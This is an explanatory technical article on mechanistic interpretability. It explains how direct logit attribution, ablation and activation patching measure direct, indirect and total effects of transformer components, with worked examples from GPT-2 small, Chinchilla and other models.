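# Indirect effects in transformer language models, and why rankings of components by direct contribution fail

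## What is the difference between a component's direct, indirect and total effect?

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Many parts of the network contribute to each score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, often start by ranking these parts by how much they matter for a particular answer.

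A component has a direct effect when its own output raises or lowers the answer's score, and an indirect effect when it changes what later components compute and so changes how they affect the score. The total effect is the two combined. The same model on the same sentence can give quite different rankings of components depending on which effect one measures, and authors do not all use the three terms the same way.

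### From tokens to logits

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of a transformer that this kind of work usually uses. At every token position, the network keeps one long vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token (some models, including GPT-2, add another for its position). Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. The stream is therefore a running sum, and a layer can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative. Here, a component is any part that adds a vector to this sum: an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron inside an MLP layer, or a learned feature, which is a unit that researchers extract from the network's activity with a separate tool.

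Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position a head computes a query from the residual stream there, and it computes a key and a value from the stream at that position and at every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on that position. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head then writes

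$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O ,$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and the two matrices fix what the head copies and in what form. An earlier component can thus influence a head through the queries and keys, which decide where it attends, or through the values, which decide what it moves.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, which gives the neuron activations. Each neuron then adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

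After the last layer, the model normalises the stream one final time. RMSNorm, the simpler variant, divides the stream by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean first and adds a learned bias at the end. The unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token, turns the normalised vector into one score per token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Researchers therefore mostly measure a logit difference, the logit of the right token minus that of a chosen wrong one.

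A standard test case is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes such prompts. Across 100,000 examples, the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one averaged 3.56. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases and gave it a mean probability of 49%.

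### Direct logit attribution

Since the residual stream is a sum, the logits can be split into one term per component. Let $c_0$ be the embedding at the last position, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ the vectors that the components add there, and $z = \sum_i c_i$ the final stream. Write $\gamma$ for the gain of the final normalisation, $\sigma(z)$ for the root mean square by which the model divides, and $u_w$ for the unembedding column of token $w$. The logit of $w$ is

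$$\ell_w = \frac{(z \odot \gamma)\cdot u_w}{\sigma(z)} ,$$

and the logit difference between a right token $w$ and a wrong token $w'$ is

$$d = \ell_w - \ell_{w'} = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{(c_i \odot \gamma)\cdot (u_w - u_{w'})}{\sigma(z)} .$$

Each term in the last sum is the direct logit attribution (DLA) of one component:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c_i) = v \cdot c_i, \qquad v = \frac{\gamma \odot (u_w - u_{w'})}{\sigma(z)} .$$

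The same approach works with LayerNorm after two small adjustments. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it can be folded into the matrices, and the bias adds a constant that isn't attributed to any component.

The formula also applies to parts of a component. Ferrando and colleagues give it for a single neuron, whose activation times its output vector is projected on the token's direction. They also give it for one source position of a head, where $a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ is projected in the same way. The logit lens, an older related method, applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at a middle layer instead of to one component's output.

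This decomposition is exact for a single run, as long as $\sigma(z)$ is the value the model computed on that prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which examines how models pick a label from examples in the prompt, states the decomposition as a proposition and uses it to measure how concentrated the direct contributions are across heads. In a Qwen model, 14 heads carry half of the direct swing in the margin between two labels, and 46 carry 80%. In SmolLM3, the counts are 8 and 45. The paper also notes that the decomposition credits every unit of logit to the last component that wrote it, regardless of which component supplied the information.

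The exactness ends when one reads DLA as a prediction of what would happen without the component. Removing $c_k$ changes the length of the stream, so the model would divide by some other number $\sigma'$. If $s$ is the full sum before division and $s_k$ is the component's share of it, the true change is

$$\frac{s}{\sigma} - \frac{s - s_k}{\sigma'} = \frac{s_k}{\sigma} + (s - s_k)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\right).$$

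The first term is the DLA. The second is an error that doesn't depend on the direction in which the component wrote. Even a long vector at right angles to the answer direction shrinks every other component's contribution. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the size of this error in the GPT-2 family. Across all attention heads of the original model, DLA with the stored scale differed from the directly measured effect by an average of 49% of that effect's size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In versions of the model with LayerNorm removed, the two agreed exactly, as the algebra predicts.

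This error is large for such a widely used formula, but an average over heads does not measure how often the order of the top heads changes. Wang and colleagues noted in 2022 that their dot products lacked the proper scaling, and that their attempts to account for the final layer norm were complicated and led to similar correlations. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) still fixes the scale at its forward-pass value, and describes this as an approximation that makes the contributions additive.

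### Taking a component out

Measuring an effect, unlike splitting up a sum, requires changing something and running the model again. Replacing a component's output is called ablation, and ablation methods differ in what they replace it with.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on the component's average output as a kind of constant. They found zero ablation noisy and instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what stays constant, so the choice of set matters a lot. Their reference prompts used the same sentence templates, but with three unrelated names instead of two. An average over the original prompts would have preserved the information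 that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with its value on one other prompt. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew the replacement values from 15 alternative prompts. The ablated layer's direct contribution fell to about zero when averaged over these prompts, but it varied widely between single replacements, so the method needs a fair number of samples. Another variant adds random noise to the embeddings and takes the replacement values from that run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, report that this variant has fallen out of favour, partly because the model can still answer if the noise is slightly too weak.

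Activation patching is the controlled form of the same idea. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect:

- clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The clean and corrupted prompts have the same length and grammar. If the model does the task, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

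In noising, one runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the output of a component, such as an attention head. One then runs the clean prompt, replaces that head's output with the stored value, lets the rest of the network continue from there, and measures how far the logit difference falls. In denoising, one stores the value from the clean run, inserts it into the corrupted run, and measures how much of the clean logit difference returns. This report defines the effect of a replacement as the original logit difference minus the patched one, so a positive effect means that the component helps. For denoising, the natural measure is the recovery, which is the patched logit difference minus the corrupted one and is also positive for a component that helps. Noising tests whether a component's clean value is necessary, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient, so the two can rank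 the same components differently.

Patching can only detect components that behave differently on the two prompts, so the choice of corruption determines what it can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that handle the person but misses those that establish that the answer is a country, because these do the same on both prompts. Similarly, in the John and Mary pair above, a head that only signals that a name comes next would show no effect. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes which name is correct and where that name appears in the sentence. Using new names throughout would also disrupt any component that tracks the repeated name. Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow changes for exploring and wide ones for confirming a finished hypothesis.

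### The three effects

Take a prompt on which the logit difference is $d$, and replace the output $c_k$ of one component with another vector $\tilde c_k$.

- **Total effect.** Replace $c_k$, let everything later recompute, and take $d$ minus the new logit difference. Every ordinary ablation measures this.
- **Direct effect.** Replace $c_k$ but keep every later component at the value it had in the original run. Only the change in the component's own contribution reaches the output.
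- **Indirect effect.** Keep $c_k$ itself, and give the later components the values that they took after the replacement. Only their response reaches the output.

Measuring the indirect effect takes two more runs after the original. The first ablates the component and stores the output of every later component. The second leaves the component intact and replaces the later components' outputs with the stored ones.

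Now hold the final scale $\sigma$ at its original value, so that the vector $v$ from the DLA formula is the same in all runs. If $c_j'$ is what a later component $j$ writes after the replacement, then

$$\text{direct} = v\cdot(c_k - \tilde c_k), \qquad \text{indirect} = \sum_{j>k} v\cdot(c_j - c_j'),$$

$$\text{total} = v\cdot\Big[(c_k - \tilde c_k) + \sum_{j>k}(c_j - c_j')\Big] = \text{direct} + \text{indirect}.$$

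The equality is exact under two conditions. First, the scale of the final normalisation must stay fixed. If it can change, each of the three experiments ends with its own $\sigma$, and the pieces no longer share a denominator. Second, the later components must take the values they have after this particular ablation.

Under zero ablation, $\tilde c_k = 0$, so the first formula gives a direct effect of $v \cdot c_k$, which is the DLA. Under mean or resample ablation, the direct effect is the DLA minus $v \cdot \tilde c_k$, the amount the replacement writes towards the answer. McGrath and colleagues, who derive this relation for a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, call the extra term typically negligible if one chooses the replacement prompts well. They define an effect as the output after ablation minus the output before, so their signs are the reverse of those here. A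 component that writes at an earlier token position cannot have a direct effect on the next-token logits, because its output must pass through an attention head to reach the last position.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that projecting a vector through the unembedding measures the vector's direct effect but cannot measure its influence through later layers.

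A short note by Wendler (2024), *Direct logit attribution*, leaves out the normalisation and writes the split as logits $= W_U a + W_U R(a)$, where $a$ is a head's output and $R$ is all the computation after it. Wendler labels the two terms direct and indirect effect. This is a good way to remember the idea, but the second term is larger than the indirect effect as defined above, because it contains everything the later components write, including what they would have written anyway. The head's indirect effect is the difference $W_U\,(R(a) - R(\tilde a))$, and computing it requires knowing what the later components do without the head.

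### Why the parts add up here

Outside transformers, the sum rule often fails. The modern definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a 2001 conference paper later posted online. In its running example, a drug for a disease causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Aspirin is the mediator, the variable through which the drug has part of its effect. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change in outcome when a patient gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have without it. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change in outcome when a patient does not get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have with it.

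Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whom the drug helps only together with aspirin. With aspirin kept at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. Suppose that aspirin alone does nothing either. Then the natural indirect effect is zero too, and still the treated patient recovers. The relation that does hold in general is

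$$\mathrm{TE}(x^* \to x) = \mathrm{NIE}(x^* \to x) - \mathrm{NDE}(x \to x^*),$$

in Pearl's sign, outcome after minus outcome before, with $x^*$ for no drug and $x$ for the drug. In the example, withdrawing the drug while aspirin stays at its treated level loses the whole recovery, which is $-1$, and $0 - (-1) = 1$. In linear systems a reversed change has the same size and the opposite sign, and the formula turns into the ordinary sum.

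The problem in the aspirin example does not arise for a component's own effects in a transformer, even though a transformer is far from linear. The drug and the aspirin multiply each other's influence on the outcome, whereas the contributions of a component and its successors are simply added at the output. This holds however nonlinearly the later components respond, as long as the model adds up what they write and divides the sum by a fixed number.

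### A model with four components

The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Each is a contribution to the logit difference. The example uses zero ablation and holds the final scale fixed.

Suppose an early head A directly contributes only 0.1 to the logit difference. A late head N contributes 3.0, but it needs A to find the right word, and without A it contributes only 0.5. Another head, P, contributes 2.0. An MLP layer E comes after P and contributes $-0.7$ times whatever P contributes, which is $-1.4$ here. The logit difference is $0.1 + 3.0 + 2.0 - 1.4 = 3.7$.

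Ablating A removes its direct contribution of 0.1 and lowers N from 3.0 to 0.5, so the total effect of A is 0.1 + 2.5 = 2.6. Ablating P removes its direct contribution of 2.0, but it also removes the $-1.4$ from E, which occurs only in response to P. The total effect of P is therefore 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6. No other component responds to N or E, so their total effects equal their direct effects.

| Component | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
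|---|---|---|---|
| N (late head) | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| P (head) | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| A (early head) | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| E (MLP layer) | −1.4 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Sum | 3.7 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

The components rank N, P, A, E by direct effect and N, A, P, E by total effect. A looked negligible by direct effect but ranks second by total effect. A researcher who kept only the two heads with the largest DLA would keep N and P and lose A, on which most of N's contribution depends.

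Direct effects under zero ablation add up to the logit difference, 3.7, because each is one term of that difference. Total effects add up to 4.8 because they count some contributions twice. The 2.5 that N writes because of A counts toward the total effects of both N and A, and the $-1.4$ from E counts toward those of both E and P. The surplus of 1.1 is the sum of the indirect effects. A direct effect is therefore a component's share of the logit difference, but a total effect is not, and dividing total effects by the logit difference gives percentages with no clear meaning.

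These effects also depend on what replaces the component's output. Suppose P writes 1.5 on average over some reference prompts. Under mean ablation, its direct effect is then $2.0 - 1.5 = 0.5$. E changes only from $-1.4$ to $-1.05$, so the indirect effect is $-0.35$ and the total effect is 0.15. The DLA of P is still 2.0. A component that does much the same on every prompt can therefore have a large DLA and hardly any effect under mean ablation, without either number being wrong.

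McGrath and colleagues' formal definition of the indirect effect does not match a diagram in their paper. The diagram shows the indirect effect as influence flowing along every path except the direct one, which agrees with the definition used here. Their Definition 3.4, however, resets the component to its original value and sets the mediators to the values they take on the other prompt. Those values can also reflect other differences between the prompts, besides the change in the component under study. Suppose that on the other prompt A writes nothing and N, whose remaining inputs have changed too, writes $-1.0$. Patching A alone still leaves N at 0.5, and the total effect of A is still 2.6. Definition 3.4 puts N at $-1.0$ and so, counting N alone, gives A an indirect effect of 4.0. The direct and indirect effects then add up to 4.1 instead of 2.6. The sum rule holds if the mediators' values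 are taken from the ablated run.

### One experiment with two names

Researchers describe the same patching experiment as measuring a component's total effect in some papers and an indirect effect in others. Both descriptions are correct because they refer to the effects of different causes.

In the definitions above, the cause is the replacement of a component. Ferrando and colleagues use the same convention when they say that activation patching estimates a component's total effect. In the other tradition, the cause is the change of prompt, like the drug, and the component is the mediator, like the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this reading to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias.

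Their example is the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They define the total effect of changing the prompt as the proportional increase in this ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. The natural indirect effect through a neuron is the change in the ratio when they keep the "nurse" prompt but set the neuron to its value on the "man" prompt. For the natural direct effect, they use the "man" prompt and hold the neuron at its value on the "nurse" prompt. In the indirect measurement, the layers after the neuron are recomputed, although the paper's description of keeping everything else at its original value is easy to misread as fixing those layers too.

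This is the same procedure as activation patching. If the original prompt is the clean one, the patching is noising, and the quantity is the component's total effect as defined above, with the replacement value taken from the other prompt. In the four-component model, suppose that A, N, P and E would all have a value of zero on the contrasting prompt. The natural indirect effect of the prompt change through N is then 3.0, although N's own indirect effect is zero. The natural indirect effect through A is 2.6, of which 0.1 is A's direct effect.

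"Direct" changes meaning in the same way. A component's direct effect is what it writes to the output itself. The natural direct effect in a mediation study is everything that gets from the prompt to the output without passing through the component, so it describes the rest of the network. The natural direct and indirect effects also need not add up to the total effect of the prompt change, because the component and the paths around it can interact inside a later head or MLP layer instead of only adding at the output. Vig and colleagues nevertheless found that the total was close to the sum in their data, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model.

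*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) also follows the mediation tradition, listing activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention as names for computing a natural indirect effect (NIE). It treats noising and denoising as two estimators of this effect. It uses the clean prompt as the treatment and the corrupted prompt as the baseline, so only denoising follows Pearl's formula exactly. Noising starts from the clean prompt and gives the NIE of the opposite change, from clean to corrupted. From here on, "natural indirect effect" or "NIE" always means the part of this clean-to-corrupted change that flows through a component, as measured by noising. "Indirect effect" without "natural" means a component's influence through later components.

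## How can a component matter if it writes nothing towards the answer?

A component whose output is orthogonal to the answer direction $v$ has a direct logit attribution of zero. But later heads and MLP layers read the residual stream through their own weight matrices rather than along $v$, so a vector with little direct effect on the logits can still change where a head attends, what it copies, or which neurons fire.

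### Changing where a later head attends

From position $i$, an attention head gives each position $j$ the score

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the query and the key, and $d_h$ is the number of entries in each. A softmax over $j$ turns the scores into the attention weights $a_{ij}$. Suppose that an earlier component adds a vector $e$ to the stream at position $i$. Leaving aside the normalisation in front of the head, the score of each position changes by $(eW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)/\sqrt{d_h}$. The answer direction does not appear in this expression at all.

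The effect on the output can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a late head adds 4 to the logit difference when it attends only to "Mary" and subtracts 4 when it attends only to "John". With equal attention weights on the two names, it contributes nothing. If an earlier head lowers the attention score for "John" by 2, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the late head contributes about 3.0. DLA attributes all of this to the late head and none to the earlier one.

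A component can also affect attention by writing at position $j$, which changes the key there. This alters the score of only that position, but it does so for every later position that might attend to it.

### Supplying what a later head copies

Writing at position $j$ also changes the value. A head that attends there with weight $a_{ij}$ adds $a_{ij}\,eW_VW_O$ to the stream at position $i$, and the contribution of this to the logit difference is

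$$a_{ij}\; v\cdot(eW_VW_O).$$

The two matrices can turn a vector at right angles to $v$ into one that points along it. When they do, the earlier component supplies the content of the answer in a form that the unembedding cannot use, and the head converts it.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known example of these routes is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the circuit backwards from the logits with path patching, which sends a replaced value along chosen connections only.

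The chain starts at "went", where two previous-token heads copy in information about the preceding token, "John". At the second "John", induction heads attend to "went" because its key now carries information about "John" and so matches their query. Duplicate-token heads at the same position attend directly to the first "John". At the last token, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and copy what the earlier heads wrote there. Their output enters the queries of the name mover heads and lowers those heads' attention to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name to the output.

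Wang and colleagues also removed groups of heads from the circuit while keeping all heads outside it mean-ablated. In the table below, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero. The intact circuit had a logit difference of 2.62 in these tests, but about 3.1 in the paper's main comparison with the full model.

| Heads removed | Where they act | What they feed | Logit difference left |
|---|---|---|---|
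| Previous-token (2.2, 4.11) | "went" | keys of induction heads | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | second "John" | values and keys of S-inhibition heads | 0.60 |
| Induction (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | second "John" | values and keys of S-inhibition heads | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | "to" | queries of name movers | 0.24 |
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | "to" | the output | 2.11 |

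The name movers make the largest positive direct contributions, yet removing them from the circuit reduces the logit difference the least, partly because backup heads in the circuit replace them. Nothing in the circuit replaces the S-inhibition heads in the same way, and the logit difference almost disappears when they are removed.

What the S-inhibition heads write explains why a projection onto the names would miss it. Wang and colleagues distinguished a token signal (which name to avoid) from a position signal (which place to avoid). To separate them, they patched in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences. Random names in the same places lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the repeated name but swapping the places of the first two names lowered it to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. Reversing both signals gave −3.16. With $S_{pos}$ and $S_{tok}$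 equal to 1 for an original signal, −1 for a reversed one and, for the token signal only, 0 for a random one, the results fit

$$d \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference.

The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads. Patching these heads from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not the positions produced less than 8% of that drop. The signal also seems to be relative, since lengthening the opening while keeping the distance between the two "John"s the same did not change the logit difference. There is no particular reason to expect a vector that encodes a distance between tokens to raise the logit of any name.

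A single component can affect the answer through several routes at once, and these effects can be in opposite directions. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the answer through the values of the S-inhibition heads but work against it through the keys of the same heads. A component's total effect measures only the net effect of all its routes.

### Acting at an earlier position

Nine of the 26 heads in the circuit act at token positions before the last one, so their direct effect on the answer is zero by construction. A more accurate estimate of the direct effect would not show that they matter.

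A ranking of heads by DLA can hide this because every head runs at every position. The ranking may well include a score for induction head 5.5, but that score measures what the head writes at "to", while the output that matters for the task is written at the second "John". To include such outputs, a ranking has to score each head separately at each position and measure something other than the direct effect.

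### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the same tools to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each. The task was to answer multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, in six subjects that the model handles well. The prompt ends with "Answer: (", and the model must name the right letter. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models of the family could not do this, naming the right letter in 25% and 26% of cases, compared with 68% for the largest model.

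The study measured the direct effect of every head and MLP layer as its direct contribution to the correct letter's logit minus its average direct contribution to the logits of all four letters, averaged over 128 prompts. Of the 5,200 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the sum of all positive direct effects.

The researchers then measured the total effect of each of these 45 components. They took the component's output on one question, patched it into a run on another question, and recorded how far the logit of the first question's correct letter rose. They wrote that the total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat".

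The two components with the largest direct effects had much lower total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this. They suggested that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, but did not test the idea. They also noted that the gap could come from the measurement, either because patching mixes activations from two questions or because the direct effects assume a fixed final scale.

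The opposite case was head 18 of layer 24 (L24 H18), which had a small direct effect and a very large total effect. Some of the 45 components are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and copy that letter to the output. The head with the largest direct effect, L40 H62, is one of them. L24 H18 attends from the last token to the end of the right answer's text, and its output at the last token feeds into the queries of the correct letter heads. When the researchers used path patching to change its output along that connection alone, those heads shifted their attention to the corresponding letter, more strongly and consistently than for any other component. L24 H18 plays much the same role as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small.

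To find where the correct letter heads get their values, Lieberum and colleagues multiplied the outputs of earlier components at the label positions by a correct letter head's own matrices and then by the unembedding. This is the value formula above with the attention weight set to one. Almost all of the letter's identity came from MLP layers, mostly after layer 15, and different correct letter heads drew on different layers. These MLP layers are hard to find because they act at earlier positions and so have no direct effect. They also do the same thing whichever answer is right, so patching them between two questions with the same four labels should change very little.

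The researchers first planned to use total effects to filter their list of 45 components, removing any whose contribution later components cancel. They dropped this plan after looking at 1,024 prompts. The total effects varied so much that even a component with a median of zero, such as L30 H26, mattered considerably on some prompts. When B was the right answer, almost every component had a negative total effect, which the researchers could not explain. They suspected that backup behaviour might be distorting the results.

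The variation alone is a weak reason to distrust total effects. The same study found that most of the 13 MLP layers contribute strongly to only one or two letters, so such a layer should have a large effect on some questions and none on others. Averaging hides this variation whichever effect one measures. The result for B is more troubling because it concerns the sign of the effect and applies to nearly the whole list.

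The study may also have missed components that matter, because it measured total effects only for those that already ranked high by direct effect. It found L24 H18 only because that head wrote just enough towards the answer to make the list of 45. Path patching found two more heads that attend to the text of the right answer, L19 H51 and L26 H20. They seem not to have been on the list, because the only heads on it that drew much from the answer texts were L24 H18 and L28 H23. The number of such heads in Chinchilla is therefore unknown.

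*How Alignment Routes* (2026) found the same pattern elsewhere. One head contributed less than 1% of the output directly, but it triggered later heads more strongly than any other head tested. Knocking it out weakened what those later heads wrote.

### Feeding an MLP layer

A component can also act through a neuron. Let $f$ be the neuron's nonlinear function, $w_{in}$ the vector with which it reads the stream, $w_{out}$ the vector that it writes, and $x$ the stream at that point. If an earlier component adds a small vector $e$, and one again ignores the normalisation, the neuron's contribution to the logit difference changes by approximately

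$$f'(w_{in}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot e)\,(v\cdot w_{out}).$$

The effect of $e$ depends on how well it matches the vector the neuron reads. It also depends on the factor $f'$, which varies with everything else in the stream, so the same $e$ can have a large effect on one prompt and none on another where the neuron is firmly off.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematical answers, found that on one set of problems, late attention heads in a Gemma model had a DLA of exactly zero for the sign the model wrote. Ablating them still changed that sign's lead over the opposite sign, because they acted through the later MLP layers. This was the only setting in which a single head's effect came close to that of a whole layer. Across the study, the best single head had under 7% of the combined effect of the MLP layers and reversed no signs.

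Whether such a head has a direct effect depends on what the procedure holds fixed. When Wang and colleagues looked for heads with a direct effect on the logits, they held the other heads fixed but let the MLP outputs change. The Gemma heads would have a direct effect by that standard, but their effect is indirect under the definition used here, which holds every later component fixed.

MLP layers also matter in the indirect-object task, though the circuit contains only attention heads. Removing the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing any one of the later MLP layers had little effect, but removing all of them together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. Ablating the later layers only one at a time would therefore have suggested that the model hardly needs them. Wang and colleagues did not work out what these later layers contribute.

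### Changing the final scale

An MLP neuron in the last layer has no later component to influence. It can still affect the logits without writing towards any of them, by changing the scale of the final normalisation. The normalisation is not a component, since it adds nothing to the residual stream, but its scale depends on what every component writes.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that some neurons work mainly in this way. Earlier researchers had found last-layer neurons with unusually large output weights but hardly any effect on individual logits, and had named them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The unembedding of GPT-2 small takes a 768-dimensional input, but about a dozen directions in that space have almost no influence on the logits. The entropy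 neurons write almost exclusively into these directions. Their output increases the norm of the residual stream, which shrinks all the logits together. This makes the model less confident but leaves its ranking of possible next tokens nearly the same.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its mean and measured the absolute change in loss (the loss is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability). They measured the total effect by letting the normalisation scale change, and the direct effect by holding it at its original value. They compared six entropy neurons of GPT-2 small with 100 random neurons from the same layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. The two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but for the entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small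 fraction of it.

The fraction of a neuron's effect that depends on the scale is $1 - \text{direct}/\text{total}$. For entropy neurons, it was about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, may explain some of this difference. A Pythia model trained with dropout had more directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero than an otherwise identical model trained without it.

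Whether such a neuron looks important depends on the output measure. Shrinking all logits by the same factor shrinks the logit difference but cannot change its sign, so checking only which answer the model ranks higher misses the effect. The loss, however, can change a good deal. One strong entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, 11.2378, slightly raises the loss where the model is right and prevents large losses where it is confidently wrong. In one text it fired after "Mes", where the model wrongly predicted "otherapy".

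Earlier heads drive this neuron, which makes the indirect route longer. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens repeated once. Induction heads detect the repetition and predict the next token with high confidence. When the researchers kept neuron 11.2378 from rising above its average level in the first half, the entropy of the model's predictions in the second half fell by up to 70%. Forcing induction head 5.1 to attend only to the first token of the text lowered the neuron's activation considerably. Doing the same to head 5.5 or 6.9 alone changed little, but adding them to 5.1 brought the neuron close to its level on text without repetition. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. DLA shows that they directly raise the logit of the expected token on repeated text, but not that they also help activate a neuron that lowers the model's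 confidence in that token.

### Successor heads as a contrast

Some heads act mainly through the direct route. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". They found these heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters and examined L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B most closely.

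Even here, an earlier component matters without writing the answer. The first MLP layer produces a representation of the current item, which the head reads and turns into the next item. Gould and colleagues used a trained linear map to read predictions directly from that layer's output, and found the successor in under 1% of cases. They mostly found common word pairs, such as "time" after "first".

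One test of what L12H0 does in ordinary text was to ablate it on samples from the Pile, a large training corpus, and sort the increase in loss by what each prompt required. Under mean ablation, prompts that called for a successor accounted for 38.2% of the increase when only the head's direct effect was removed, 27% when the total effect was removed, and 6.5% when only the indirect effect was removed. Resample ablation gave 33%, 30% and 5.8% respectively.

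On "greater-than" prompts, the next token comes later in the series than an item in the text but is not its immediate successor, as when "third" follows "first". Their share was 10% for the total effect and 12% for the indirect effect under mean ablation. L12H0 therefore does a different mix of tasks through later components than it does directly, and succession is only a small part of what it does through them. A ranking by DLA would find this head and also point to its main function.

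Each of these percentages is a share of the loss increase under its own kind of ablation, not the size of an effect. The 6.5% could be a small part of a large indirect effect or of a small one, so the shares alone do not establish Gould and colleagues' conclusion that the direct effect is the largest. The total share also does not always fall between the other two. For prompts where the head copies an earlier token, resample ablation gave 11% for the direct effect, 8% for the indirect effect and 6.2% for the total.

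## When does a large direct contribution not reach the output?

DLA can also give a high score to a component that the answer hardly depends on. This happens when a later component removes what the earlier one wrote.

### Two large scores and a small sum

Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that a transformer has many more neurons and head output dimensions than residual stream dimensions. They speculated that some components therefore manage the stream like memory and clear directions that earlier components set. In this process, a component writes a vector $b$ to the stream, and components in the following layers read and use it. A later component then reads $b$ and writes $-b$, which frees that direction for other content.

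Suppose that the erasing component writes $-\rho b + r$, where $\rho$ is the share of $b$ that it removes and $r$ is the rest of its output. The two scores are then

$$\mathrm{DLA}(\text{writer}) = v\cdot b, \qquad \mathrm{DLA}(\text{eraser}) = -\rho\, v\cdot b + v\cdot r .$$

With $v\cdot b = 2.0$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 0$, the writer scores 2.0 and the eraser scores −1.8, so together they add only 0.2 to the logit difference. If the eraser writes nothing when $b$ is absent, removing the writer lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, yet a ranking by DLA would still put the writer near the top. P and E in the four-component model above are a milder case of this cancellation.

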